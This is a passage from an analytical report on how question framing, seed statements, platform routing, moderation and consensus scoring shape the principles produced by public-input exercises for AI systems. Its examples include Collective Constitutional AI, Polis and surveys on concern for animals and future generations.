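Question formats also differ in whether giving more concern to one group means giving less to another. In *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz, Iyer and colleagues, 2019), 131 Americans divided a fixed number of "moral units" among 16 groups, from immediate family to all things in existence. The more conservative they were, the larger the share they gave to humans (r = 0.32). Among another 263 people, who could give out as many units as they liked, the correlation was 0.14, and conservatives and liberals did not differ detectably in the total they gave to nonhumans. The difference between the two correlations could be due to chance (p is about 0.08), so these results don't establish that the fixed total created much of the political difference.

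*Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion* (Law, Bae and colleagues, 2026) reports a better comparison, in which the same 899 people did both tasks. Participants first rated their moral concern for categories including animals and future generations, then divided 100 points among the categories (described in Dolan, 2026, *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong*). In the free ratings, people who cared more about distant beings did not care less about those close to them. When dividing the points, participants could give more to one category only by giving less to another, and liberals gave more to plants and future generations than conservatives did, and slightly less to family and friends. Everyone put family and friends first under both formats.

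Asking "Should the model weigh harm to animals?" resembles the free rating, and asking "Which should the model put first?" resembles the budget. The fairer question depends on what the model will be doing. A user loses almost nothing when the model suggests one meatless dish on a menu, so asking people to trade that suggestion against something else would invent a conflict. Giving each hen more space in a poultry shed costs money, which a free rating would leave out.

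### The price of a future life

In the early 1990s, Cropper, Aydede and Portney asked people in about 3,000 American households to choose between two pollution-control programmes of equal cost (*Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, 1994). In a typical version, Program A would save 100 lives now and Program B would save 200 lives in 25 years.

The answers can be turned into a discount rate, the percentage by which a life loses value for each year it lies in the future. If δ is the rate, a life saved in T years is worth e^(−δT) of a life saved today. A person is indifferent between X lives now and Y lives in T years when X = Y × e^(−δT), which gives

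δ = ln(Y/X) / T

Somebody who chooses Program A must have a rate above ln(200/100)/25 = 0.028, or 2.8% a year. The interviewer then increases the number of lives Program B saves. If the respondent switches to Program B when it saves 1,000 lives, the rate must be below ln(1,000/100)/25 = 0.092, or 9.2%. This person's rate is therefore between 2.8% and 9.2%. Cropper and colleagues varied the second number at random, which let them estimate the distribution of rates and its median.

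| Years until the future lives are saved | Lives the median respondent required for each life today | Implied discount rate per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2.3 | about 17% |
| 25 | 6 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 44 | 3.8% |

At any of these rates, future lives count for much less than present ones. Some 47% of respondents preferred saving 100 lives today to saving 7,000 lives 100 years from now. About 10% preferred the future programme even when it saved fewer lives.

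A convener cannot report a single discount rate from the table, because the rate depends on the time horizon in the question. Applied over a century, the five-year rate would require about 17 million future lives for each life today, but the median respondent required 44. The question's designer chooses the horizon, and any of the three is defensible.

The discount rates also reflect more than how much people value future lives. Cropper and colleagues asked respondents who always chose the present to explain why. In the survey with horizons of 25 to 100 years, 31% of them said that technology would provide other ways to save people in the future, and another 15% said that the future was uncertain. Those respondents may have valued a life in 2090 as much as one today but doubted that Program B would be needed or would work, even though the question stated the number of lives saved as a fact.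 Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*, separates some of the ideas covered by the word "discounting", such as giving less weight to one's own future and giving less weight to other people who will be alive then.

An earlier experiment by the same researcher, reported in *Measuring intergenerational time preference* (Frederick, 2003), tested different versions of a survey on 401 respondents. The implied rates at which people traded future lives for present ones varied dramatically with the question, and many formats revealed no preference for current generations. Frederick's explanation is that each way of asking evokes some considerations, such as uncertainty, and suppresses others. With 401 people spread over many versions, the experiment couldn't estimate any one rate precisely. Still, the same public could appear to value one life today as much as 44 future lives,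 or to value present and future lives equally, depending on the question. Those answers would lead to very different rules for an AI model.

### Prompts about human extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked extinction as the worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% dead and extinction. Choosing the second means judging extinction to be uniquely bad, presumably because it also prevents future generations from existing.

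Fewer than a quarter of participants found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version. The share rose to about four in ten when the researchers added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, which pointed out that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but would have no future after the larger one. It was somewhat higher again when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, which removed the immediate deaths from the comparison. When participants were told that the survivors' descendants would have a long and extremely good future, the share was about three in four.

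The reminder shifted opinion substantially but did not produce a majority, so a convener using majority rule would have reached the same decision without it. The promise of a wonderful future would have reversed that decision, but it also changed the question, because nobody can guarantee such a future.

### When the question specifies that a being can feel

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 American adults in May 2024. The survey defined a being with subjective experience as one that perceives the world from its own point of view and has feelings such as pleasure and pain. About 22% agreed that the welfare of AI systems without subjective experience should be protected, compared with about 43% for AI systems with it and about 91% for animals. The contrast between these items is not a framing effect, because they describe different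 beings and it is reasonable to answer them differently.

Granting the AI system an inner life closed less than a third of the gap with animals. People may have found the premise hard to accept, or they may care about more than the capacity to feel. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) similarly found, in six studies with 2,217 participants, that most people put humans ahead of animals even when the animals had equal or more advanced mental capacities.

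Describing one AI can also change people's attitudes toward AI in general. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments in which 2,702 participants read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Reading about a sentient AI increased moral consideration for AI in general more than reading about an autonomous one did. Learning that the AI in the story can feel is a sensible reason to give it more consideration, but the story gave readers no evidence about any other AI.

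### Information, attention or invention

Changing a question's format can change the answer in at least three ways. The new format may give respondents relevant information, such as that a being can feel pain. It may remind them of something they already believed but weren't thinking about, such as that extinction leaves nobody to recover. Or respondents may have had no view and formed one on the spot from whatever the question supplied.

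How the convener should respond depends on why the answers shifted. If new information caused the shift, the convener should check that information and give it to everyone. If the question reminded people of something they already knew, everyone should get that reminder, along with reminders of opposing considerations. If people were inventing answers, a better question won't recover their real view, and the emptiness version of the steering objection is correct for that topic.

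Laham's experiment and the third one by Bastian and colleagues come close to ruling out information as the explanation, because neither gave participants any facts about animals. The format could still have given a hint, since participants who see every being start inside the circle might infer that the researcher thinks they belong there. The second experiment by Bastian and colleagues can't rule out information, because it used editorials. Schubert, Caviola and Faber best separate information from attention, because they tested the reminder and the wonderful future as separate conditions, and most adults already know that an extinct species has no future. The reasons that Cropper and colleagues collected, and Frederick's results, also fit the attention explanation, since people who are thinking about uncertainty will answer differently from people who aren't.

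It is harder to tell whether a format draws attention to concerns people already have or leads them to invent new ones. Somebody who ticks more animals after writing an essay may have done either, and a single measurement straight afterwards would look the same. The study by Law and colleagues offers some help. The same people answered in two formats and kept family and friends at the top in both, so they had evidently not made up that part of their ranking for the occasion. A stronger test would assign people to a format at random, show everyone the other format, let them revise their answers, and ask again a month later. If the groups' answers converged and stayed together, attention would be the better explanation. If people's answers followed whichever format they had seen last, they were probably inventing them.

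### Do framing effects make moral judgements unreliable?

In *Framing Moral Intuitions* (2008), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong took up a more general version of this problem. He used framing effects to argue against moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. He argued that whether an act is wrong doesn't depend on a researcher's wording or on which case comes first, so a belief that changes with either must be wrong in at least one version. Because moral beliefs often change in this way, he concluded that nobody should trust one without independent confirmation, which means that none is justified without inference.

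Joanna Demaree-Cotton replied in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2016) that it matters how often framing changes people's intuitions. A moral intuition can be reliable if framing is unlikely enough to determine its content, just as a thermometer can be reliable if it is only occasionally wrong. If 60% of people call an act wrong under one description and 40% do under another, the description changed the answers of 20% and may have had no effect on the other 80%. Applying this calculation to the published experiments, Demaree-Cotton estimated that framing leaves roughly four in five intuitions unchanged.

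That estimate is on the generous side, because the difference between two groups shows only the net change, and people who switch in opposite directions cancel each other out. In the example, at least 20% of people give an answer that depends on the description, and in principle everyone could. Sinnott-Armstrong can also reply that people can't tell by introspection whether their own intuition is one of the four in five that are stable. But many of the shifts in surveys about animals and future people aren't evidence for his argument. Moving a life-saving programme from 5 years away to 100, or specifying that an AI can feel, changes the facts of the case, and a careful person's judgement should change with them. Laham's two tasks, which differ only in the instruction, are a much better example of what Sinnott-Armstrong had in mind.

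Even if Demaree-Cotton is right about individuals, a convener still has a problem, because question format could change which view has a majority. Suppose 64% of the public would tell the invented developer's model to weigh harm to animals. Four in five people would give the same answer however the developer asked, but a different format would move the remaining fifth from yes to no. Support would then fall to 44%, and the principle would lose its majority even though most people's judgements were stable.

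## Seed statements and agendas in completed AI public-input exercises

The format of a question can change the result only if the question is on the agenda. Several conveners have published enough for outsiders to see where their agendas came from and some of the effects those agendas had.

### Collective Constitutional AI up to the votes

The fullest record comes from Collective Constitutional AI, the 2023 exercise in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans for principles to train a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) reports that a survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. Participants had to report having discussed generative AI or ChatGPT with friends or family in the past month and having read news about it in the past four months. Huang and colleagues assumed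 that this would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. The screen probably admitted a smaller and keener part of the public than that, since many people who have heard of a product have neither discussed it nor read about it.

Participants saw the invitation "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" and then voted on short statements on Polis. The team modified the software so that nobody could add a statement before casting 30 votes, or before voting on everything available if there were fewer than 30 statements. This reduced duplicates and nonsense. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. (The published average is 34, which is what one gets by dividing the votes by the number of statements instead of the number of people.)

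The organisers began the conversation with 21 seed statements. Seven drew on the constitution that Anthropic was already using to train its Claude models. They wrote the rest to cover a range of views, from "The AI should be obedient to the user" to "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities". They labelled the candidate statements by type to keep the mix fairly even.

According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the Collective Intelligence Project moderated the submissions alone, using criteria that the two organisations had set in advance. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly phrased, technically infeasible or about product features. That left 275 statements, about a quarter of the number submitted. The team later selected the best-supported ones and merged them into 75 principles.

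### Whether the seeds mattered

Huang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the seeds had made "a material difference in the final output". They reasoned that, with 275 statements in circulation, only the first few voters would have been more likely to see the seeds than participants' statements. This argument is their only support for the claim, because they did not run the exercise with a different set of seeds. Anthropic gave the same argument and acknowledged that the team could have chosen different examples.

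The argument is partly right. If Polis had drawn statements at random from the final 275, a person casting 38 votes would have seen about three of the 21 seeds. But on the same assumption, more than nine in ten people would have voted on at least one seed by their thirtieth vote, when they could first write a statement. The earliest participants had to vote on all 21 seeds before adding anything, because the conversation still held fewer than 30 statements. Later participants saw those early additions as examples, so the seeds could have influenced people who saw hardly any of them.

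The organisers' pilots also showed that seeds affect what people write. Without seeds, participants were often confused and proposed statements outside the scope of the exercise. The seeds may have taught people the right form (a short sentence beginning "The AI should") without suggesting ideas to them, but the design doesn't separate the two effects.

Given those pilots, an unseeded run would not be a neutral baseline. If the convener doesn't write the first statements, the first few participants set the examples for everyone else. A group whose first three participants worried about jobs might spend much of its time on jobs. The convener would also gain influence through moderation, because more submissions would be off topic and have to be removed.

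The seeds had a more direct effect on the final principles. Nine of the 21 seeds reappear among the 75 principles, either almost word for word or merged with participants' statements, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution. Seeds had to score high enough for inclusion, like any other statement, and they did about as well as the rest, since slightly under half of all 275 statements qualified. Participants also came up with some of the same ideas independently. For example, someone submitted "AI should not encourage racism", which the team merged with a seed about racist and sexist remarks. Participants seem less likely to have arrived unprompted at a principle against "torture, slavery, or cruelty", a phrase that goes back to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by way of Anthropic's constitution.

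The organisers' account of public opinion also used seed statements as examples. To illustrate the similarity between the public's principles and its own, Anthropic quoted one about "universal equality, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination", which was a seed that the organisers had based on Anthropic's constitution. To illustrate disagreement between the two opinion groups that Polis found, Anthropic quoted two "conflicting public statements", both of which the organisers had written. One ranked the common good above individual rights, and the other ranked liberty above collective welfare.

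The votes on these statements are still evidence of what participants thought. But the organisers estimated that the two constitutions overlap by roughly 50%, and some of that overlap exists because they copied statements from one constitution into the conversation that produced the other. Different seed statements might have produced less overlap.

### No animals, no future generations

None of the 21 seed statements mentions animals or future generations, and nor do any of the 75 principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, although 13 of the principles contain the word "human", "humans" or "humanity". The closest are the principle against cruelty, one against harming "the user or anyone else", and one against threatening or eradicating humanity. Anthropic's own 58 principles at the time did not mention either group, though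 one was about which response was less risky for humanity "in the long run". The public therefore did not remove a mention of either group that the developer had included.

The final list of principles does not show why animals are missing from it. Perhaps none of the 1,002 participants thought of animals when asked about a chatbot, perhaps moderators removed a statement about them, or perhaps too few participants agreed with one. Only the last would mean that the public had considered the matter and rejected it. The organisers published their data from before and after processing, so a search of the statements could show which happened.

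Moderation could exclude animals unintentionally. The moderators preferred rewording statements to deleting them, and they changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users". This edit is sensible, but it limits the statement to users. If they had changed a participant's "Never be cruel" to "The AI should never be cruel to users", the statement would no longer have covered animals, and there would have been no record of a decision about them. The team also removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. The team would presumably have removed a request to report animal abuse for the same reason.

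Animals did appear in a question the researchers wrote to compare the finished models, about whether to ban dogfights to the death. The model trained on the public's principles answered yes and called dogfighting cruel, while the model trained on Anthropic's principles declined to advise. Huang and colleagues took this as a difference in how readily the models engaged with harmful topics. A single question about a practice almost everybody condemns provides very little evidence of how either model would treat hens.

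### Seeds in 119 other conversations

The number of seeds in Collective Constitutional AI was close to the median for the 119 Polis conversations that Gelauff studied. Gelauff counts a statement as an opening seed if the convener wrote it before anyone had voted on another person's statement. By the end of the median conversation, opening seeds made up 17.6% of all statements. The share ranged from 4% to 32% in the middle half of conversations, and the highest was 77%.

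How many participants vote on a seed statement depends on how many other statements the convener allows. In 48 of the conversations, the list was short enough for people to finish, and the median participant voted on 93% of the available statements, so nearly everyone voted on nearly every seed. In Collective Constitutional AI, a participant who cast 38 votes covered only about 14% of the statements that remained after moderation.

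The convener's agenda and the participants' sometimes overlap. In 61% of conversations, the convener added more statements after voting had begun. Gelauff found that 9.8% of these closely matched something a participant had already submitted, while only 0.2% matched something submitted later. Polis doesn't let conveners edit a statement, so many of the matches are probably participants' ideas that the convener reworded and reposted.

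Disagreements made up 29.4% of votes on opening seeds, compared with 17.0% of votes on participants' statements. This is some evidence against the crudest form of the bias charge, that conveners used seeds to manufacture agreement. A convener who wants to map opinion has a good reason to write contested seeds, because answers that everyone shares can't sort people into groups. The organisers of Collective Constitutional AI labelled eight of their 21 seeds as potentially controversial.

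But contested seeds can steer the results in another way, because they help determine which disagreements define the opinion groups. Statements score higher on group-aware consensus when they appeal to all of those groups. A conversation seeded with arguments about free speech may divide people differently from one seeded with arguments about farming, so the same principle about animals could score well in one and badly in the other.

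### How routing distorts the comparison

The gap between 29.4% and 17.0% may also come partly from the rule that Polis uses to select the next statement. If S is the number of votes a statement has received, the full rule is

a = (agree votes + 1) / (S + 2)

p = (pass votes + 1) / (S + 2)

priority = [(1 − p) × (E + 1) × a × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

E measures how far the statement lies from the centre of Polis's map of opinion, and is larger for statements that separate the groups. The last factor favours new statements, starting at 9 and falling to 3 after ten votes. A statement's chance of appearing next is proportional to its priority.

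Because agreement raises a statement's priority, unpopular statements get fewer votes and have less effect on the overall rate of disagreement. Suppose 10% of people disagree with one participant's statement and 60% disagree with another's. If each gets 100 votes, 70 of the 200 votes are disagreements, or 35%. If the popular statement instead gets 180 votes and the unpopular one 20, only 30 are disagreements, or 15%, though nobody's opinion has changed. This affects seed statements less because there is little else to show at the start and conveners can set Polis to show seeds first.

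Gelauff also compares the statements by counting each one once, however many votes it received. Among statements with at least seven votes from people other than the author, a majority agreed with 70.1% of opening seeds and 84.2% of approved participant statements, so the gap isn't entirely due to how the votes are spread. But an unpopular participant statement may never reach seven votes, and the convener has already removed some of the weaker ones. Participants may also write agreeable statements because they have seen which ones do well. Gelauff concludes that the data don't show whether conveners are more willing to write something people will reject or participants feel pressure to please.

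The bug that made routing nearly uniform for 16 months makes a partial test possible. If the gap is just as large in conversations from that period, the usual routing rule can't be the main cause. Gelauff proposes this comparison but has not carried it out. Conversations from those 16 months differ from earlier ones in topic and convener, so even a clear result should be read with some caution.

The formula also puts statements about unfamiliar subjects at a disadvantage, because passing lowers a statement's priority and people pass when they aren't sure. Suppose that after ten votes a statement about hens has 3 agreements, 2 disagreements and 5 passes, and a statement about honesty has 9 agreements and 1 disagreement. With the same E, the honesty statement is 21 times as likely to appear next. Most of the voters with an opinion on the hen statement agreed with it, but it could seldom be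 shown because the other half of the first ten voters had never thought about the question.

### What moderators remove

In Gelauff's data, the statements that moderators rejected drew 9.3 points less agreement and 6.7 points more passes than other statements in the same conversation with as many votes, but no significant increase in disagreement. Moderators therefore seem to have been removing statements that people found unclear or irrelevant, as their job requires, more than opinions that people disliked.

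That comparison covers only 1,212 of the roughly 17,000 rejected statements, those with at least ten votes from other participants. In a strictly moderated conversation, a rejected statement may never have reached any voters, so its popularity is unknown. Polis doesn't tell people whether the convener accepted their statements, so someone whose statement about slaughterhouses was rejected would have no more reason to complain than someone whose statement was unpopular.

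Collective Constitutional AI removed about 76% of statements in moderation, compared with a median of 30.1% in Gelauff's open-ended conversations. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because some conveners leave in duplicates that this team took out. Still, the organisers' argument that the seeds made little difference covers only the 21 statements they added, not the roughly 850 that moderation removed.

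### When animals are the agenda

In 2025 the Collective Intelligence Project ran an exercise with the opposite agenda, the survey on animals described earlier. It was the fifth of the organisation's Global Dialogues, and its subject was AI and animal communication. According to *Global Dialogues*, a partner organisation can add a question to a general dialogue or help to create one on its own subject. The partner here was the Earth Species Project, which builds the technology the questions were about. Participants answered standard poll questions, wrote comments and voted on one another's.

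Both organisations were open about this, but the partner's interest is still visible in the conclusions. The Earth Species Project's *What the World Thinks About AI and Animal Communication* describes "a clear mandate from the global public" to build these technologies with humility and deploy them with care. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that 45.2% of participants considered AI for understanding other species a good use of technology, 11 times as many as rejected it. This means about 4% rejected it and about half neither endorsed nor rejected it.

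The two questions about legal representation differed in content as well as format, so the gap between their favourable responses (42.6% and 11.8%) may not be due to format alone. The first was about a representative such as a lawyer, on the premise that AI had improved people's insight into animals' needs. The legal option in the second went further, giving animals a status "similar to the rights of a minor child". Participants also had to choose between that option, building relationships and shared decision-making, even though a person can want all three.

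If the same people answered both questions, then even if everyone who chose the legal option had also said yes to a representative, at least 30.8% of participants (42.6 minus 11.8) said yes and then chose a different option as the best approach. Measuring the effect of format would require a split-ballot experiment in which some people judged a proposal alone and others judged it, with the same wording, alongside alternatives.

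A convener with both figures can choose which to emphasise. The Collective Intelligence Project's article on the results carries the heading "relationships before rights", while a summary page in the organisation's *Global Dialogues* series reports "high levels of openness to legal representation for other species". The Earth Species Project emphasised a third figure, that 60% believe animals should take part in human democracy in some capacity. This total combines support for very different proposals, from letting animals vote directly on issues affecting them to giving them an advisory role or a human proxy.

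Neither the 2023 exercise nor the dialogue about animals shows how much people would care about animals when they also had other concerns to weigh. Nobody asked about animals in the 2023 exercise, so a developer that read only the 75 principles it produced might conclude that the public has nothing to say about them. The organisers of the dialogue made animals its subject, and 61.5% of participants thought that input from nature should inform decisions about agriculture and food.

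### When the agenda comes from the developer's own rules

OpenAI took the agenda for its 2025 exercise from the Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team wrote prompts around 12 of those rules that people might reasonably dispute, including "Be empathetic", "Express uncertainty" and rules on erotica and political manipulation. None of the 12 is specifically about animals or future people. Participants saw up to 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each.

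They then used a scale from −10 to 10 to rate six criteria that the team had supplied for judging answers to that prompt. They could add their own criteria, but nobody else saw them. A participant who wrote that an answer about recipes should mention animal suffering therefore couldn't persuade anyone or find out whether anyone agreed. On Polis, such a statement could reach other people.

In the fuller of the two scores that Hitzig and colleagues built from the ratings, a criterion's weight is proportional to its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A supplied criterion with 16 raters therefore has twice the weight of an equally well-rated criterion that only its author could rate. This formula makes sense because one person's rating is weak evidence of what a group wants. But the evidence for participants' own ideas was weak only because the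 design kept those ideas private, so nobody else could rate them.

OpenAI reported that participants agreed about 80% of the time with rankings that a model produced by applying the Model Spec, and acknowledged that its choice of prompts had shaped the feedback. The 80% figure covers subjects where OpenAI already had a rule. The exercise could therefore show that people disliked an existing rule, such as one about erotica, but was much less likely to show that they wanted a rule about something the Model Spec left out. The largest disagreements concerned sexual, political and pseudoscientific content.

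### An experiment on seeds

None of these conveners assigned seeds or agendas at random. Gelauff's 119 conversations differ in topic, country, recruitment and moderation, all of which may affect both the seeds and the results. A convener preparing a conversation on a divisive subject will probably write divisive seeds and attract divided participants. If conversations with few seeds produced more statements about animals, the small number of seeds might be the reason, or conveners who write few seeds might choose broader subjects. Studying 1,000 conversations instead of 119 would measure the correlation more precisely but would not show which explanation is right.

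The invented developer could find out by recruiting 3,000 people and randomly dividing them among 20 Polis conversations of 150 each. Ten conversations would start with 21 seeds that mention neither animals nor future people. The other ten would start with the same list, except that one seed about harm to animals and one about people not yet born would replace two of the originals, matching them in approximate length and tone. Instructions, moderation criteria and scoring would be the same in all 20, Polis would give every statement an equal chance of being shown, and the moderators would not know which version a conversation used. The developer would then count how often an animal principle passed and record whether it was the seed or a participant's statement.

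The developer has to randomise whole conversations because participants in a conversation read each other's statements, so the comparison has 20 results, not 3,000. If an animal principle passed in 8 of the 10 conversations with the animal seed and in 2 of the 10 without it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 2% of the time. With 7 against 3, the figure is 18%, which is inconclusive. Twenty conversations can detect only a large effect, but a seed could well have a large effect on whether a subject comes up at all.

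At the end, all 3,000 people would vote on the same short list of statements, including the ones about animals and future people. This would separate the seeds' effect on the agenda from their effect on opinions, which finished exercises mix together. If 64% supported the animal statement under both versions but the principle passed only where the developer had seeded it, the seeds would have changed the agenda but not opinions. Leaving the subject out would have decided the result, and the developer could fix this by making sure every conversation included it. If support was 64% under one version and 45% under the other, the seeds would have changed opinions, and adding the missing subject would itself be a form of persuasion.

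Conveners can deal with routing, the platform's choice of which statements each participant sees, with less effort. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) points out that two algorithms can share control of a platform, each choosing some of the statements a participant sees. An ordinary exercise could let Polis choose most of the statements and draw ten per person at random, with a submission deadline so that late statements also have time to collect votes. In an exercise the size of Collective Constitutional AI, each of the 275 statements would get about 36 randomly assigned votes, whatever its topic. The estimate for any one statement would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

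## Multiverse analysis of the steps from public input to AI principles

When voting closes, the convener has a table of agreements, disagreements and passes. Turning that table into the list of principles the developer needs takes a series of decisions. These decisions are much easier to test than seed statements or moderation, because anyone who has the votes can redo the analysis with different choices.

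### Running every defensible analysis

Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. Their example was a paper by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius, which reported that fertility affects women's religiosity and politics differently depending on whether they are single. Steegen and colleagues listed five steps at which the original team could reasonably have processed its data differently, and took the alternatives from that team's earlier papers where they could. For the paper's first study, they listed five definitions of the fertile days, two ways of estimating the start of the next cycle, three ways of classifying women as single or attached, three rules for irregular cycles and two for women who were unsure of their dates.

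That makes 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Steegen and colleagues dropped 60 that mixed two inconsistent measures of cycle length and ran the original test on the other 120. The published result had a p-value of 0.012, but only 7 of the 120 specifications gave a p-value below 0.05. If fertility had no effect, the expected number would be 6.

The second study's results were less clear. For four of its five outcomes, between 42% and 57% of 210 specifications were significant. A grid of all the p-values showed that the result for social attitudes depended mostly on how researchers classified women who had ticked "dating or involved with only one partner". The effect was significant in nearly every specification that counted them as single, but disappeared when they were counted as attached. A clearer answer option would have removed that decision and cut the 210 specifications to 70. Steegen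 and colleagues call this deflating the multiverse. They point out that preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis in advance, doesn't serve the same purpose, because researchers still report only one analysis.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, describe a method closely related to multiverse analysis. The analyst graphs the results of all the specifications, identifies which decisions affect the results most, and then tests all the specifications jointly. An earlier version of the paper limits the set to specifications that are "theoretically justified, statistically valid, and non-redundant". Of three published findings they tested, one was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

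Honest experts make different choices when they work independently. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to almost three times the odds (2.93). Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. Silberzahn and colleagues report that neither the analysts' prior beliefs, nor their expertise, nor the peer-rated quality of their work readily explained the differences. For researchers who can't recruit 29 teams, they recommend a multiverse analysis or a specification curve, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*.

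Part of that spread arose because the teams were not all answering the same question. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman's *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* cites a reanalysis by Auspurg and Brüderl, who found much less variation once they kept only the analyses that plausibly estimated the same quantity.

*One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) also uses multiverse analysis, to study fairness in machine learning. It varies how a developer builds a model that predicts public health insurance coverage and how an evaluator measures the model's fairness. The evaluation choices alone could give the same model very different fairness scores, so a developer could pick the ones that made a discriminatory model look fair. A convener who chooses the scoring rule after seeing the votes could likewise pick the rule that gives the result they want.

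### Sorting participants into groups

Collective Constitutional AI used Polis's standard method for finding opinion groups. Each participant's votes form a row of numbers, one per statement. Principal component analysis finds the two directions in which the rows differ most and uses them to place participants on a two-dimensional map, where people who vote alike are close together. The k-means algorithm then divides participants into k clusters. It assigns each person to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing.

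Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, explain that Polis tries two to five clusters and compares the results by silhouette coefficient, which measures how much closer people are to their own cluster than to the next one. Huang and colleagues ended up with two groups. In 2024, 104 people used the Taiwanese consultation process vTaiwan to vote online on how the country should regulate AI, and Polis found five groups.

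Neither number necessarily corresponds to a real division in the public, because k-means will split even a continuous cloud of opinion into as many clusters as the analyst requests. The analyst also has to decide whether two dimensions are enough and how to treat missing votes, which matters a lot when most votes are missing. Gelauff's regrouping changed the number of groups in many conversations, which suggests that the count can be fragile.

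### How group-aware consensus behaves

In symbols, the group-aware consensus (GAC) by which Huang and colleagues ranked the statements is

GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s), multiplied over every group g in G

where P(agree | g, s) is the estimated probability that a random member of group g agrees with s. The score is 1 if everyone in every group agrees and 0 if there is any group in which nobody does. Its purpose is to protect minorities, since a statement that one group firmly rejects will score badly however popular it is elsewhere.

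In Collective Constitutional AI, a statement needed a score of about 0.723 to be included. Suppose the invented developer uses the same cutoff, and its statement on animal welfare has 92% support in a group containing 70% of participants and 70% support among the rest. Overall support is 0.7 × 92% + 0.3 × 70% = 85.4%, but the score is the product of the two groups' support rates, 0.92 × 0.70 = 0.644, so the statement fails. If support had been 85.4% in both groups, the score would have been 0.729 and the statement would have passed.

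The formula gives every group equal weight regardless of size, and Yang and Bachmann note that k-means often produces uneven groups. In this example, one person switching to agree raises the score about three times as much in the smaller group as in the larger one. A score also can't exceed the agreement rate in the least favourable group. If 5% of participants formed their own group and 60% of them supported the animal statement, it would fail even if everybody else supported it.

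Whether that is reasonable depends on what divides the groups. If the smaller group raises poultry, its doubts about a principle on animals deserve extra attention. But the software forms groups from votes on every subject, so the smaller group may have split off over free speech.

The number of groups matters as well:

| Number of groups | Score of a statement with 90% support in every group | Support needed in every group to score 0.723 |
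| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.810 | 85.0% |
| 3 | 0.729 | 89.8% |
| 4 | 0.656 | 92.2% |
| 5 | 0.590 | 93.7% |

With the same votes, a statement that 90% of every group supports passes comfortably with two groups, barely passes with three and fails with four. Splitting a group can never raise a statement's score, because the product of the two new groups' support rates is no larger than the lower rate, which can't exceed the original group's rate. A cutoff chosen for two groups is therefore a much stricter test when there are five. A convener who takes a fixed number of top-ranked statements mostly avoids this problem, because all the scores fall together, but statements with uneven support can still change rank.

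Passes lower a statement's score because the formula uses the probability of agreeing among everyone who voted, including those who passed. Suppose that in each of two groups 60% agree with a statement about hens, 10% disagree and 30% pass. Its score is 0.36, the same as if everyone who passed had disagreed. Leaving out the passes would raise agreement to 85.7% and the score to 0.735, enough for the statement to be included. Both treatments are defensible because a pass is neither support nor opposition. The choice matters most for subjects that people have seldom thought about. Huang and colleagues did not analyse which statements drew passes, but they published the votes needed to do so.

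### Where the cutoff came from

Scores in Collective Constitutional AI ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a mean of 0.64 and a median of 0.70. To set a cutoff score, the team counted the distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and found 95. Two people independently broke the public's statements into ideas and settled their differences by consensus. The team then took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 ideas, which put the cutoff at 0.723.

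The team made the new constitution about as long and dense as the old one because it expected its training algorithms to work more reliably that way. Matching the two also made the resulting models easier to compare. But it meant that the length of the public's list depended on how much Anthropic had already written. If Anthropic's constitution had contained 150 ideas, more of the public's statements would have become principles.

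Huang and colleagues say that there was no "true" reference point and name several alternatives. They could have set another threshold, or matched the number of principles instead of the number of ideas, which would have cut the public's list from 75 principles to 58. They could also have kept every statement and used the scores to decide how often training drew on each one. Then the invented animal statement, with its nearly average score, would account for about 0.4% of draws. With a cutoff, it would account for none if it failed and 1.3% if it passed, assuming training drew on all 75 principles equally. Weighting would soften the cutoff's all-or-nothing effect but would give some influence to statements such as "AI should be an ordained minister".

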